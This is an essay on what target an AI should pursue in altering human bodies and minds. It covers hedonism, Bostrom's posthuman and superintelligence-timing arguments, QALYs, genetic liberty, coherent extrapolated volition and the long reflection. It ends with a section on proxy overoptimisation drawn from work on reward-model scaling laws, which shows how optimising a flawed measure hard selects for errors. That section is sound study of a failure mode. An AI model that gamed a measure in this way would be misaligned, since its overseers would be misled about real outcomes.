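A health service that has to choose between restoring hearing and extending lives must judge how much each would benefit the people affected. Some philosophers and economists would make that benefit the only goal. They think health matters because it makes lives go better, so they would aim for the best lives, even if that means going beyond normal health. On this view, the line between therapy and enhancement has no importance of its own. Two short boys have equal claims to growth hormone if they would gain equally from it, even if only one of them has a faulty gland.

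Welfare here means how well a life goes for the person living it, so a painter whose pictures delight millions can still have low welfare. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and an AI would change different things in the body depending on which theory it followed.

### Pleasure, satisfied preferences and objective goods

Hedonists think a life is good to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks suffering. An AI with this target would work mainly on the brain. In *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that hedonist parents should pick the embryo with the highest natural level of serotonin and, if genetic engineering becomes good enough, give their children brain chemistry that keeps them in permanent ecstasy. He takes this as a reason to reject hedonism.

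Other philosophers think a life goes well when people get what they want. An AI could help by improving health, intelligence and lifespan, which are useful for almost any goal. But it could also change what people want. A child who grows up to achieve all three of their ambitions has a higher success rate than one who achieves six out of ten. Sparrow points out that, on this view, parents could do best by selecting genes that reduce ambition or curiosity. Defenders can reply that only the desires people would endorse after careful, informed reflection should count. This only partly answers the objection, because someone engineered to be easily pleased might still be satisfied after careful reflection.

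Objective-list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are common examples. An AI following such a list would strengthen the abilities these goods depend on, such as memory, attention and affection. Sparrow finds such theories plausible but inherently controversial. A monk and an entrepreneur would write very different lists, and the AI would need to know whose to use.

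All three theories count chronic pain, dementia and early death as bad, so doctors have seldom had to choose between the theories. The choice becomes unavoidable once someone can set moods and desires directly.

### Abolishing suffering

David Pearce, a British philosopher, has proposed the most ambitious version of the hedonist target. His 1995 manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, on the site HedWeb, argues that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could abolish suffering in all sentient life. Pain and low mood evolved because they helped genes spread, so he sees no reason to keep them if something else can serve the same function. In Sentient Developments (2009), he wrote that the manifesto predicts the world's last unpleasant experience will occur within about a thousand years, probably as a minor pain in some obscure sea creature.

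Pearce would replace suffering with "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss, according to EA Forum's *David Pearce*. People would still feel better or worse depending on what happened to them, rather than living in permanent ecstasy. If moods now range from −5 to 5 on some scale, he might shift that range to 5 to 15. A woman who touched a hot stove would drop from 12 to 6 and pull her hand away without feeling bad.

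This answers Sparrow's example, but nobody has shown that a drop in pleasure would protect people as well as pain does. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they get no warning to stop. Pearce's design would keep a warning, but it might be too easy to ignore.

People have defended pain for bad reasons before, which helps the case of Pearce's supporters. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* describes how some nineteenth-century doctors opposed painless childbirth, including an American professor of obstetrics who thought labour pains were healthy. In 1847 a New York medical journal reported the belief that pain was vital to surgery. But an anaesthetist removes pain for a few hours and watches the patient throughout, whereas Pearce's proposal would change how people feel for life, and their children would inherit the change.

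Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, which usually means someone who prioritizes reducing suffering over adding happiness. An old objection to this view is that painlessly killing every sentient being would also end suffering. Pearce wants our descendants to live in bliss, but a target that counted only suffering would give no reason to prefer his plan to painless extinction.

He also says his project is compatible with many values, because people could be happier and still care about the same things. An objective-list theorist might disagree. If a father felt only slightly less blissful than usual at his daughter's funeral, his mood would have changed in the right direction, but many people would think something valuable was missing from his life.

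### Posthuman capacities

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Nick Bostrom (2008) defends a broader target that doesn't depend on any one theory of welfare. He calls a being posthuman if its healthspan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. A person who stayed vigorous until 170 would qualify. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people could benefit from becoming posthuman in some way. He sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

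His main argument is that people already want more of these capacities, including those with the most experience of them. Most ninety-year-olds would like another healthy year, and they can judge this better than they could have at twenty. He also suspects that gifted musicians want to improve at least as much as people with little talent. If each increase so far has been worth having, it would be odd if the benefits stopped at the present human maximum.

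The evidence for this is stronger for lifespan than for cognition, where Bostrom relies on anecdotes and personal observation. Even for lifespan, surveys give confusing results. In one he cites, only 27% of people said they wanted to live to 100 or beyond. But in the same survey, 64% said yes when asked whether living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol. Bostrom suggests that the second question felt more like a real choice, so people were less inclined to give the answer society approves of. It may also have made them picture themselves as fit centenarians.

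One objection is that a person who changed so much would no longer be the same person, so she wouldn't be around to benefit. Bostrom replies that a baby changes at least as much in growing up, and nobody thinks this is bad for the baby. The comparison works best if the changes are gradual and chosen, and leave memories and relationships intact. It also works better for lifespan than for mood, because a man whose ageing stopped overnight would still wake up with the same memories and plans.

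Bostrom's conclusion is too general to serve as a target. He accepts that some posthuman lives would be horrible, and an AI would need a theory of welfare to tell them from the good ones.

### The reversal test

Many people think society would be worse off if everyone lived much longer or became much cleverer. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) offer a way to check whether this judgement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

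Suppose a woman thinks it would be bad if people stayed healthy until 100 instead of 80. We can test her view by asking whether it would be good if they stayed healthy only until 60. If she thinks this would be bad too, she must believe that 80 is better than both 60 and 100. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the age people happen to stay healthy until were also the best one, so she should explain why it is. If she can't, she has reason to doubt her original judgement.

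Status quo bias can be strong. Bostrom and Ord describe a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with the more reliable service chose to keep it, and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable service, 58% chose to keep it and 6% chose the more reliable one.

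The President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying the test to its own argument. After describing the problems that longer lives might bring, it asked whether medicine had already gone too far and should reverse some of the gains. It said it wouldn't favour that, and that the present lifespan isn't necessarily ideal. But it never explained why both longer and shorter lives would be worse.

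Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes pass the test. They consider four kinds of reason for leaving a trait alone:

- Evolution may already have found the best value, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body.
- Changing may cost more than it gains. If everyone grew four inches taller, people would need new clothes, cars and doorways and get little in return.
- The change may be too risky.
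- The people who benefit may be different people, whom nobody has a duty to create.

To address these reasons together, they imagine that a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent gene therapy to restore people's intelligence to its old level. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so people will become cleverer than before. Almost nobody would add more poison to prevent this. They argue that it would therefore also have been good to use the therapy if there had never been any poison, because people would have ended up equally clever.

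This is a good argument for a modest increase in intelligence, and the same reasoning could support a few more healthy years. It is much weaker for very large changes. Bostrom and Ord note that a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. Someone could consistently think that 90 healthy years would be better than 80 but 1,000 would be worse. The test also has little force against Sandel, who seems to want parents to have less control over their children than they have now, so he isn't defending the status quo.

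### Choosing the best child

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu applies the welfare target to people who don't exist yet. In 2001 he argued that couples should choose, from the children they could have, one whose life they can expect to go at least as well as any of the others. He calls this principle procreative beneficence, and it includes choosing for traits unrelated to disease, such as intelligence.

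The principle can't rest on harm to the child. If a couple picks embryo A when embryo B would have had a better life, the child from A has no complaint, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Sparrow argues that Savulescu therefore bases the duty on what parents want for their children, which makes it too weak. Parents might have a reason to choose the best embryo, but they could also have reasons to leave things to chance. A real moral duty would hold whatever the parents wanted. It would also be very demanding, yet people don't blame parents who don't spend all their spare money on their children or teach them English, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish.

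Sparrow also argues that if the duty were real and everyone met it, everyone would choose the same kind of child, because "best" means the top of a ranking, even if many kinds of life are good. He thinks this is uncomfortably close to the eugenics of the 1930s. The favoured kind of child would also reflect society's prejudices. In a racist country, a child with lighter skin may have better prospects, so parents who wanted the best life for their child would have a reason to select for pale skin.

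Savulescu has a partial reply to the first point. His principle allows ties, and a quiet scholar and a cheerful athlete might have equally good lives. Couples also choose from their own embryos, which differ from other couples'. *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life* (Savulescu and Kahane, 2009) describes the principle as a "significant moral reason", which other reasons can outweigh. A couple could therefore refuse to reinforce racism even if that meant a slightly harder life for their child. Savulescu would leave the legal choice to parents, including deaf parents who want a deaf child.

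Following the principle will hardly make children more alike if a couple is choosing among five embryos. But if an AI could write any genome and rank the resulting lives on one scale, all parents who trusted the ranking would be choosing from the same list. Variety would then depend on many lives being tied at the top.

### Turning welfare into a number

The earlier choice between restoring hearing to 10,000 people and giving 1,000 cancer patients two more years shows how QALYs work. Suppose that the deaf patients will live another 20 years, that life without hearing has a weight of 0.9, and that the cancer patients' extra years have a weight of 0.7. These weights are only illustrative.

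| Treatment | People | Years each | Gain in weight | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore hearing | 10,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Extend life with cancer | 1,000 | 2 | 0.7 | 1,400 |

Restoring hearing produces far more QALYs than treating the cancer patients. Even if deafness had a quality weight of 0.99, restoring hearing would still produce more, with 2,000 QALYs, although each deaf patient would gain only 0.2 QALYs and each cancer patient 1.4. In a QALY total, many small gains can equal a few large ones, and people who think the dying have a stronger claim will object to that.

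The weights usually come from surveys. In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as, say, ten years in a wheelchair. Someone who answers eight gives life in a wheelchair a weight of 0.8. National health systems often average the answers of members of the public, most of whom have never lived with the condition they are judging. QALYs therefore measure people's preferences about health, which makes them closer to the preference theory of welfare than to hedonism.

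People who have a condition often give it a higher weight than people without it do. Bostrom cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. In the study, 40.8% of patients wouldn't give up any time alive in exchange for excellent health, which implies a weight of 1. Another 27.8% would give up at most one month in twelve, which implies a weight of at least 0.92. The people who made decisions on their behalf expected them to give up much more. However, a patient may refuse to trade because she is afraid of dying, so her refusal doesn't prove that she feels well.

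The gap is also large for paraplegia. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with it, but most people who have it find their lives worth living. Bostrom thinks the difference arises because healthy people underestimate how well patients adapt. Disability advocates object that a health service using the public's weights would build this mistake into its decisions. An economist could ask patients instead, but patients may have adapted partly by giving up things they used to want. This is a mild form of the problem with Sparrow's easily pleased child.

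The advocates' other main objection, which better surveys wouldn't answer, is that QALYs give less value to extending a disabled person's life. Suppose two women have the same cancer and a drug would give either of them ten more years. One uses a wheelchair, and each year of her life is weighted at 0.8, so treating her produces 8 QALYs and treating the other woman produces 10. The health service would then have a reason to save the woman who can walk. In 1992 the US government rejected Oregon's first plan to ration public healthcare partly because its rankings undervalued the lives of disabled people.

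Raising the weight to 1 would make the two women's claims equal, but a cure for paralysis would then produce no QALYs. Some economists instead count every added year as a full year, and use the weights only for years the patient would have lived anyway. This also makes the women's claims equal, but a drug that saved the life of the woman in the wheelchair and let her walk would score no higher, for those ten added years, than one that only saved her life. No single weight seems to express both that her life matters as much as anyone's and that she might benefit from walking.

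### How much risk a longer life is worth

A target that counts only years of life can lead to extreme conclusions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would benefit people alive today to launch a superintelligent AI that might end ageing but might also kill everyone. He compares this to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day.

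In the simplest version, people can either launch it now or never. Without it, they have an average of 40 years left. If it works, their risk of dying stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Their average remaining life is then 1 divided by 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

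(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The arithmetic is correct, and the result hardly depends on the rough figure of 40 years. With 50 years left, the limit would still be 96%. The result also depends little on how fast AI could solve biology. If treatments took another 20 years to arrive after a successful launch, the limit would fall only to about 95%, even though nearly 40% of people would have died in the meantime.

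The limit is much more sensitive to how people value distant years. Bostrom adds several adjustments in later models, and applying them to the simple choice gives these results:

| Assumption | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all equally valuable | 97% |
| 1,400 years, each extra year worth somewhat less | 93% |
| 1,400 years, future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% |
| As above, but life after the launch is twice as good | 72% |
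| 60 years, all equally valuable | 33% |

The second row uses a figure that Bostrom takes from health economics. With that figure, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. At a 3% annual discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now.

Some people would say that anyone who reaches about seventy has had a full life, so extra centuries would add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He thinks it seems plausible mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost independence, which the treatments he imagines would largely remove.

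In reality people could also wait while researchers made the AI safer. Each year of waiting costs the lives of those who die that year, but it also reduces the risk for everyone else. Under Bostrom's assumptions, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, this comes to about 32%. Starting from a risk of 50%, people would wait almost nine years and then launch with nearly a one in three chance of killing everyone. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. His more detailed models therefore often recommend reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years.

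### Objections to the timing model

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that dies at launch. One online critic used this to construct a deal in which 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years per person, so under the simple model the deal is worth taking, though most people would find it monstrous. The critic argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse, because the 3% who survive in the constructed deal could have children and rebuild.

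In reply, Bostrom said the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. These distinctions are reasonable, but they all depend on things that a total of life-years leaves out.

Bostrom also deliberately leaves everyone who might be born later out of the model. He notes that his own earlier work found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations counted. Giving them a little weight changes the answer considerably. In the example above, people who launch after nine years have a life expectancy of 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%. Bostrom has said that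 he doesn't endorse the narrower view as the whole of ethics and is working out what one part of a more complex view implies. He also points out that governments spend far more on living citizens than on the distant future.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, fears that policymakers might take Bostrom's paper literally as a guide to policy. He says it also misrepresents living people, most of whom would never accept a large chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life, and many of whom care about what happens after they die. Bostrom does discuss concern for children and grandparents, and thinks the two roughly cancel out, but he considers only people who are already alive.

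Häggström also wants consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The surgery comparison supports him, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation would probably lengthen her life. Bostrom writes that his paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but that leaves open who should decide.

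Bostrom notes that if effective anti-ageing treatments arrived before superintelligence, it would make sense to wait much longer for a safe launch. If a less powerful AI helped to cut the death rate to a tenth of its present level, people could expect to live another 400 years. With the same rate of safety progress, the best time to launch by his formula would be when the risk had fallen to about 3%, rather than 32%. If the risk started at 50%, the wait would be about 53 years, and most people alive at the start would still be alive at launch.

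## No common target: individual choice and postponed judgement

An AI aiming for health or welfare would need someone to define a healthy body or a good life, and thoughtful people disagree about these definitions. Some writers would therefore avoid setting one target for everyone. Some of them would let individuals choose for themselves and their children, while others would postpone the largest choices until people understand them better.

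### The genetic supermarket

Individual choice is easiest to defend for adults who change only themselves. Transhumanists call the right to do this morphological freedom, and it includes the right to refuse any change. Amodei has a similar idea, biological freedom. He thinks everyone should be able to "choose what they want to become", and sees this as continuing seventy years of progress in birth control, fertility treatment and weight management. But biological freedom also covers reproduction, where parents make choices for their children.

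The best-known proposal to let parents choose is a footnote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a 1974 book by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He complained that biologists treat genetic engineering as a design problem, first specifying the best types of person and then worrying about who will control the process. He suggested a "genetic supermarket" instead, where biologists would fill parents' orders within certain moral limits. Singer's *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket* quotes Nozick's main reason, that it "involves no centralized decision fixing the future of human type(s)".

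One argument for leaving the choice to individuals is that people want different things for their children, and no government has a good way to settle who is right. Another is that governments have badly abused the power to decide. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one, and the Nazis later murdered tens of thousands of disabled people. Singer sees a vast moral difference between those policies and parents' voluntary use of genetic tests. According to Sparrow's *A not so new eugenics*, defenders of the "new" eugenics similarly say that, unlike the old kind, it would respect individual rights and many ideas of a good life.

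A third argument is that individual choice would limit how many children any one mistake harms. Suppose 10,000 couples select embryos, and any rule for selecting them has a 1% chance of causing a serious hidden harm. If all the couples use the same rule, all 10,000 children have a 1% chance of being harmed together. If the couples divide evenly among 100 unrelated rules, on average one rule will be harmful, and it will affect 100 children. The expected number of harmed children is 100 either way, but with many rules a disaster is far less likely, and doctors can find the bad rule by comparing the children. Parents would lose this protection if they all relied on one company's polygenic score or one AI's advice.

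### Where parents' freedom would end

Nozick didn't say what his moral limits were. The philosopher Nicholas Agar tried to work them out in his 2004 book *Liberal Eugenics*. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his two main principles are that parents may introduce any genetic trait they would be allowed to leave unchanged, and that they may use genes to produce any trait they may produce through upbringing. Under the first, for example, parents may choose blue eyes because nobody thinks they must change a child's blue eyes. Agar's main restriction is that parents may not reduce the child's "real freedom", though the reviewer finds it unclear what this means.

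Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *The principle of genomic liberty*, would give parents even more freedom. He proposes a right to choose a child's genome that protects parents against the state, much as the right to free speech protects speakers. The state could still ban some choices, including those that are clearly very unsafe, remove a core part of human nature such as empathy, or do extreme harm to other people. He says he knows next to nothing about law and expects to revise the details.

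The two proposals give different answers in several cases:

| Parents' choice | Agar | Benson-Tilsen |
|---|---|---|
| Deaf parents choose a deaf child | No, because it reduces real freedom | Yes, with strong protection |
| Parents choose lighter skin to spare a child from racism | No, because society should fix the racism | Yes, by default |
| Parents refuse to prevent a disease | Possibly wrong | Yes, with very strong protection |

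Agar's answer about skin colour conflicts with his own first principle, since nobody thinks parents must change a child's light skin. The reviewer adds that Agar's reason could apply to all enhancement. If parents could choose cleverer children, for example, voters might care less about making life good for people who aren't clever.

Agar also has trouble explaining why the risks are worth taking. He says the benefits could build up over many generations, but the reviewer replies that he can't count benefits without deciding what an improvement is. Agar could answer that almost everyone sees having fewer painful diseases as an improvement. That seems right, but it wouldn't justify taking risks to choose a child's height or temperament.

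Sparrow's *Liberalism and Eugenics* presents a broader dilemma. If parents decide freely, their existing ideas of a good life will limit the lives open to their children. If the state protects children from their parents, it is again making decisions about eugenics. But how much the state decides matters a great deal, because a government that bans a few severe harms has less power than one that ranks embryos. Officials would still have to decide what counts as a core part of human nature, even for a short list of bans.

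### Children who cannot consent

Benson-Tilsen responds to the problem of consent by arguing that the children will grow up and say what they think. If many of them wish their parents had chosen differently, later parents, clinics and perhaps lawmakers can respond. He would therefore allow a ban on any change that leaves a child unable to report their state of mind, such as making them so obedient that they say nothing without permission.

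This check would be slow. If clinics produced 1,000 children a year with some new trait, about 20,000 would be alive before the first turned twenty. It would also fail for children engineered to be easily pleased, because they would probably approve of the choice even though they could speak freely. Interviewers could compare them with their unmodified siblings, but would still have to decide whether contentment was what mattered.

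Habermas objects that a child can't argue with a genetic choice the way they can with an upbringing. Agar replies that upbringing can be just as hard to escape, and that genes only change the probability that a child will lead a particular kind of life. This reply works well for most traits influenced by many genes, but less well for deafness, where one altered gene can decide the outcome.

Singer's test for that case is that if it would be child abuse to inflict a condition on a newborn, parents may at least take steps to prevent it. He thinks deaf parents who had a surgeon destroy their baby's hearing would wrong the child, even though the child would gain a place in their community. Parents may therefore prevent deafness, but the test doesn't show that they may never choose it. Editing a hearing embryo to make it deaf resembles the surgery, while selecting an embryo that is already deaf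 is different because that child could not otherwise have existed.

Benson-Tilsen would protect both choices because he doesn't want the law to stop a minority from renewing itself. He is undecided about whether the choices are moral. His argument is strong against a government that wants to eliminate deaf people, but it gives the community's survival a lot of weight in a decision that mainly affects one child.

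### Access and costs to others

Singer doubts that the supermarket would harm its customers or their children, but he worries more about everyone else. Parents might reject unusual embryos even when nobody knows what the unusual genes do, which could make society less varied. They might also pay for height, although part of the benefit comes from being taller than other people. Benson-Tilsen agrees that choosing a very tall son puts others at a disadvantage. He would leave this to social disapproval and perhaps to clinics' own rules, such as waiting periods, rather than to the law.

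Singer's most serious objection is that rich parents could turn their wealth into genetic advantages. In 1999, advertisements in American university newspapers offered $50,000 for the eggs of an athletic woman at least 5 feet 10 inches tall with very high test scores. Parents who can't pay aren't helped by freedom from state interference or a wide choice of products. Benson-Tilsen's principle doesn't include a right to access, though he supports one in spirit. Amodei acknowledges that access raises important questions.

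Unequal access wouldn't necessarily divide people into two castes, because parents would want different amounts of enhancement, and luck and upbringing would still matter. But this depends on the size of the advantage. If enhancement raised a group's average on some ability by one standard deviation, a randomly chosen unenhanced person would still outperform a randomly chosen enhanced person about 24% of the time. If it raised the average by three standard deviations, this would happen less than 2% of the time. Subsidies would then be much more urgent, because ordinary talent would rarely make up for having parents who couldn't afford enhancement.

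### When a change alters the person choosing

Amodei expects people to gain control over anger, fear and attention as well as their bodies. Even adults may find it hard to judge whether such changes are good for them. Suppose a woman who values time with her friends above her career takes a drug that makes her more ambitious. Afterwards she prefers her career and is glad she took the drug, but her approval may just be an effect of it. If the drug wears off, she can remember both states and decide again, which she could not do if the change were permanent.

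The same problem could affect a whole society. Millidge (2025), in *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment*, considers a plan to create highly intelligent people who would then work out how to make AI safe. He thinks the plan would need its own way to ensure that these people have good values. People already have selfish drives, power often corrupts them, and nobody can copy a trustworthy person or restore an earlier version of a dangerous one.

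Kaarel responds in *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* with an argument from two assumptions: small changes to how an agent is made usually cause small changes in its values, and humanity's present values are pretty good. If so, somewhat modified people, growing up in somewhat modified societies, would probably have pretty good values too. Kaarel compares this to an archer who has hit the target and shoots a similar arrow in a similar way.

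This is a reasonable argument for modest changes, and Millidge's own view of morality supports it. He thinks people learn their moral values mostly from culture and language. If so, a child with a better memory who grows up among ordinary people should learn much the same values as they do.

The argument is weaker for extreme changes. Millidge discusses selection that might, on a simple extrapolation, produce IQs in the 300s. Researchers estimate genetic effects by studying people who already exist, so they have no data on how such a person would behave. An experiment would take about twenty years. Kaarel expects the supply of helpful genetic variants to limit early progress, which would give people time to react.

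Small changes can also add up. If each generation kept 95% of its parents' values, only about 60% of the original values would remain after ten generations. Millidge points out that values have already changed enormously without genetic engineering, and that ours would appall many of our ancestors. Keeping human nature fixed therefore wouldn't keep values fixed, but it doesn't follow that every change is equally good. Kaarel distinguishes what a society would conclude after careful reflection from what it merely drifts into. Those who would postpone the largest choices rely on the same distinction.

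### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes how a superintelligent AI might do that reflection on humanity's behalf. He didn't trust programmers to choose moral principles for everyone, so he wanted the AI to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured together and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed.

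Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. A harder question might be whether Fred would want to stop feeling grief. Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how far to trust the AI's prediction:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the answer is. Fred might decide either way, depending on what happens to him.
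- **Muddle** is how far Fred contradicts himself. He might regret losing his grief and also resent keeping it.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the answer to Fred as he is now.

The AI could give more weight to a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people than to a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would also need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it. If people's wiser selves valued grief for reasons nobody today could follow, that would be a reason not to abolish grief, but not a reason to make people grieve more. Yudkowsky was revising these rules as he finished the paper, and he meant the scheme only as a starting point that humanity's predicted wishes could replace.

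He dislikes ageing and describes growing weaker and sicker with time as the "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer, but his scheme wouldn't give his opinion extra weight.

The scheme could fail because people's wishes might not converge, however much they learned. Yudkowsky says the AI should then leave options open or shut down safely, but someone would still have to decide what to do about grief or ageing. The programmers would also have to define what it means to think better before the AI could work out what anyone's wiser self would want. A priest and an atheist would choose different teachers for Fred, and his wishes might depend on which teachers he had. Yudkowsky hoped that different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result, but he accepted that they might not.

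If the AI predicted that people would want something for reasons they couldn't understand, they also couldn't easily tell whether the prediction was profound or mistaken. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't want humans to override one another's choices based on such predictions. He thinks a human helper should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, so a doctor couldn't use the theory to overrule a patient.

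### The long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that people do the reflecting themselves. In their "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then debate what the most flourishing society would be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, describes the long reflection as one example of a viatopia, a society that is on track for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody in it knows what that future is. MacAskill compares such a society to a teenager who gets a good education before choosing a career.

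He contrasts it with aiming at a fixed utopia, which later generations would probably find abhorrent, and with solving urgent problems one at a time. He thinks people can't use the second approach to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and safer first.

A viatopia would need things that are useful whatever people later decide, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and a low risk of catastrophe. It would also need to keep options open and have debates in which better arguments tend to win. For individuals, MacAskill cites John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. These include health and intelligence, so people who don't agree on a final target still have a reason to cure diseases now.

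At the present death rate, roughly three billion people would die during a fifty-year pause. Medicine couldn't prevent all of those deaths, but a pause that stopped research on ageing would be hard to justify to those who died. The long reflection is more attractive if it delays only choices that later generations couldn't undo.

It also needs someone to keep those choices open. A government strong enough to stop others from making irreversible changes might be strong enough to impose its own. MacAskill wants viatopian institutions to be hard to overturn, but any such institution closes off some options. The debate could also go wrong if people altered their minds biologically during it. A drug that made everyone content with the present could end the debate early without anyone objecting.

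### How narrow the target might be

MacAskill has another reason not to settle on a target too soon. In an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that futures close to the best possible are probably rare, even if humanity survives and becomes very rich. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50%.

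They imagine a society of a hundred billion free, happy people who live in peace and protect nature. This society might still mistreat digital minds or have the wrong view of wellbeing, even though many people would consider it good enough. Its members might also have engineered themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives. They wouldn't notice the loss, so their contentment wouldn't prove that they had chosen well.

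Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the argument with a model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If four factors score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is only 0.03. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach at least half that value.

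This result depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If a future's value were their average instead, about 69% of futures would be at least half as good as the best one in a thousand. Multiplication makes sense when one factor is worthless without another, as a long life might be without any happiness. It makes less sense if a free and healthy society still has considerable value without diversity. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as those full of suffering.

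Under Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition of value, if the peaceful society has less than half the value of the best future, a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than a guarantee of the peaceful society. Many people would find that hard to believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that even someone who accepted it might think it wrong to take such a gamble.

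The model therefore doesn't show that the target is narrow, but people can have reason for caution without being sure that it is. If there is a fair chance that a popular choice would lose much of what matters, it is worth making some sacrifice to keep that choice reversible.

### What people could do now

Supporters of individual choice and of postponed judgement could both allow adults to take treatments for disease, including a drug that slowed ageing. People could refuse the drug or stop taking it, and longer, healthier lives would give them more time to reflect. Both groups could also let adults try drugs that affect mood or attention, preferably ones that wear off. A drug that improved memory would be less worrying than one that made people obedient or easily satisfied, because people taking it would be better able to notice a mistake.

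Permanent changes need more caution, and heritable ones need the most. An edit to an adult's liver cells may last for life but ends with that person, whereas an edit to an embryo can pass to grandchildren. Choosing among a couple's own embryos is less drastic because it adds no new genetic variants to the population. Even Benson-Tilsen's principle doesn't protect variants that no human has ever had, or large untested changes to the genome. A cautious programme could therefore start with treatments for adults, then use embryo selection against severe diseases, and consider heritable edits only after long follow-up.

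The main disagreement would be about parents who want to choose a healthy child's intelligence or temperament. Benson-Tilsen would generally let them, and learn from what the children later say. Someone who wanted to keep options open might limit the first group to a few thousand families and wait twenty years for the results. Waiting would protect later children from a mistake, but would deny a generation the benefit if the parents were right.

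## What happens when a measure of health is optimised hard

Whatever target people choose, they have to give it to an AI in measurable form. Researchers who want longer healthspans might ask for drugs that lower the reading on an ageing clock, and even a cautious trial of embryo selection would need something to measure in its first few thousand families. How much people lose by using such a proxy depends on the size and kind of its errors, what it leaves out, and how hard the AI optimises it.

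### Ordinary errors and enormous ones

Suppose researchers are looking for drugs that add years of healthy life. Each drug has a true effect *V*, but the researchers see only a score

*U* = *V* + *E*,

where *E* is an error unrelated to *V*. Suppose also that *V* and *E* both follow bell curves and average zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that the expected true effect of a drug with score *U* is then

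*U* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*E*)),

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. If the error has three times the variance of the true effect, only a quarter is real. The fraction in this formula is the square of what Scannell calls predictive validity.

With errors of this kind, the score overstates a drug's benefit, but drugs with higher scores are still better on average. If *V* and *E* both have a standard deviation of two years, the best-scoring of 1,000 drugs will appear to add about 9.2 years but actually add about 4.6. Researchers should discount the scores, but they have no reason to stop searching.

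Suppose one drug in 1,000 interferes with the test and gets an enormous score unrelated to its real effect. A small search will probably include no such drug, but a large one almost certainly will, and that drug will rank first.

| Drugs tested | True gain from the winner, ordinary errors only | True gain with rare enormous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 3.5 years | 3.2 years |
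| 1,000 | 4.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 10,000 | 5.4 years | about 0 |

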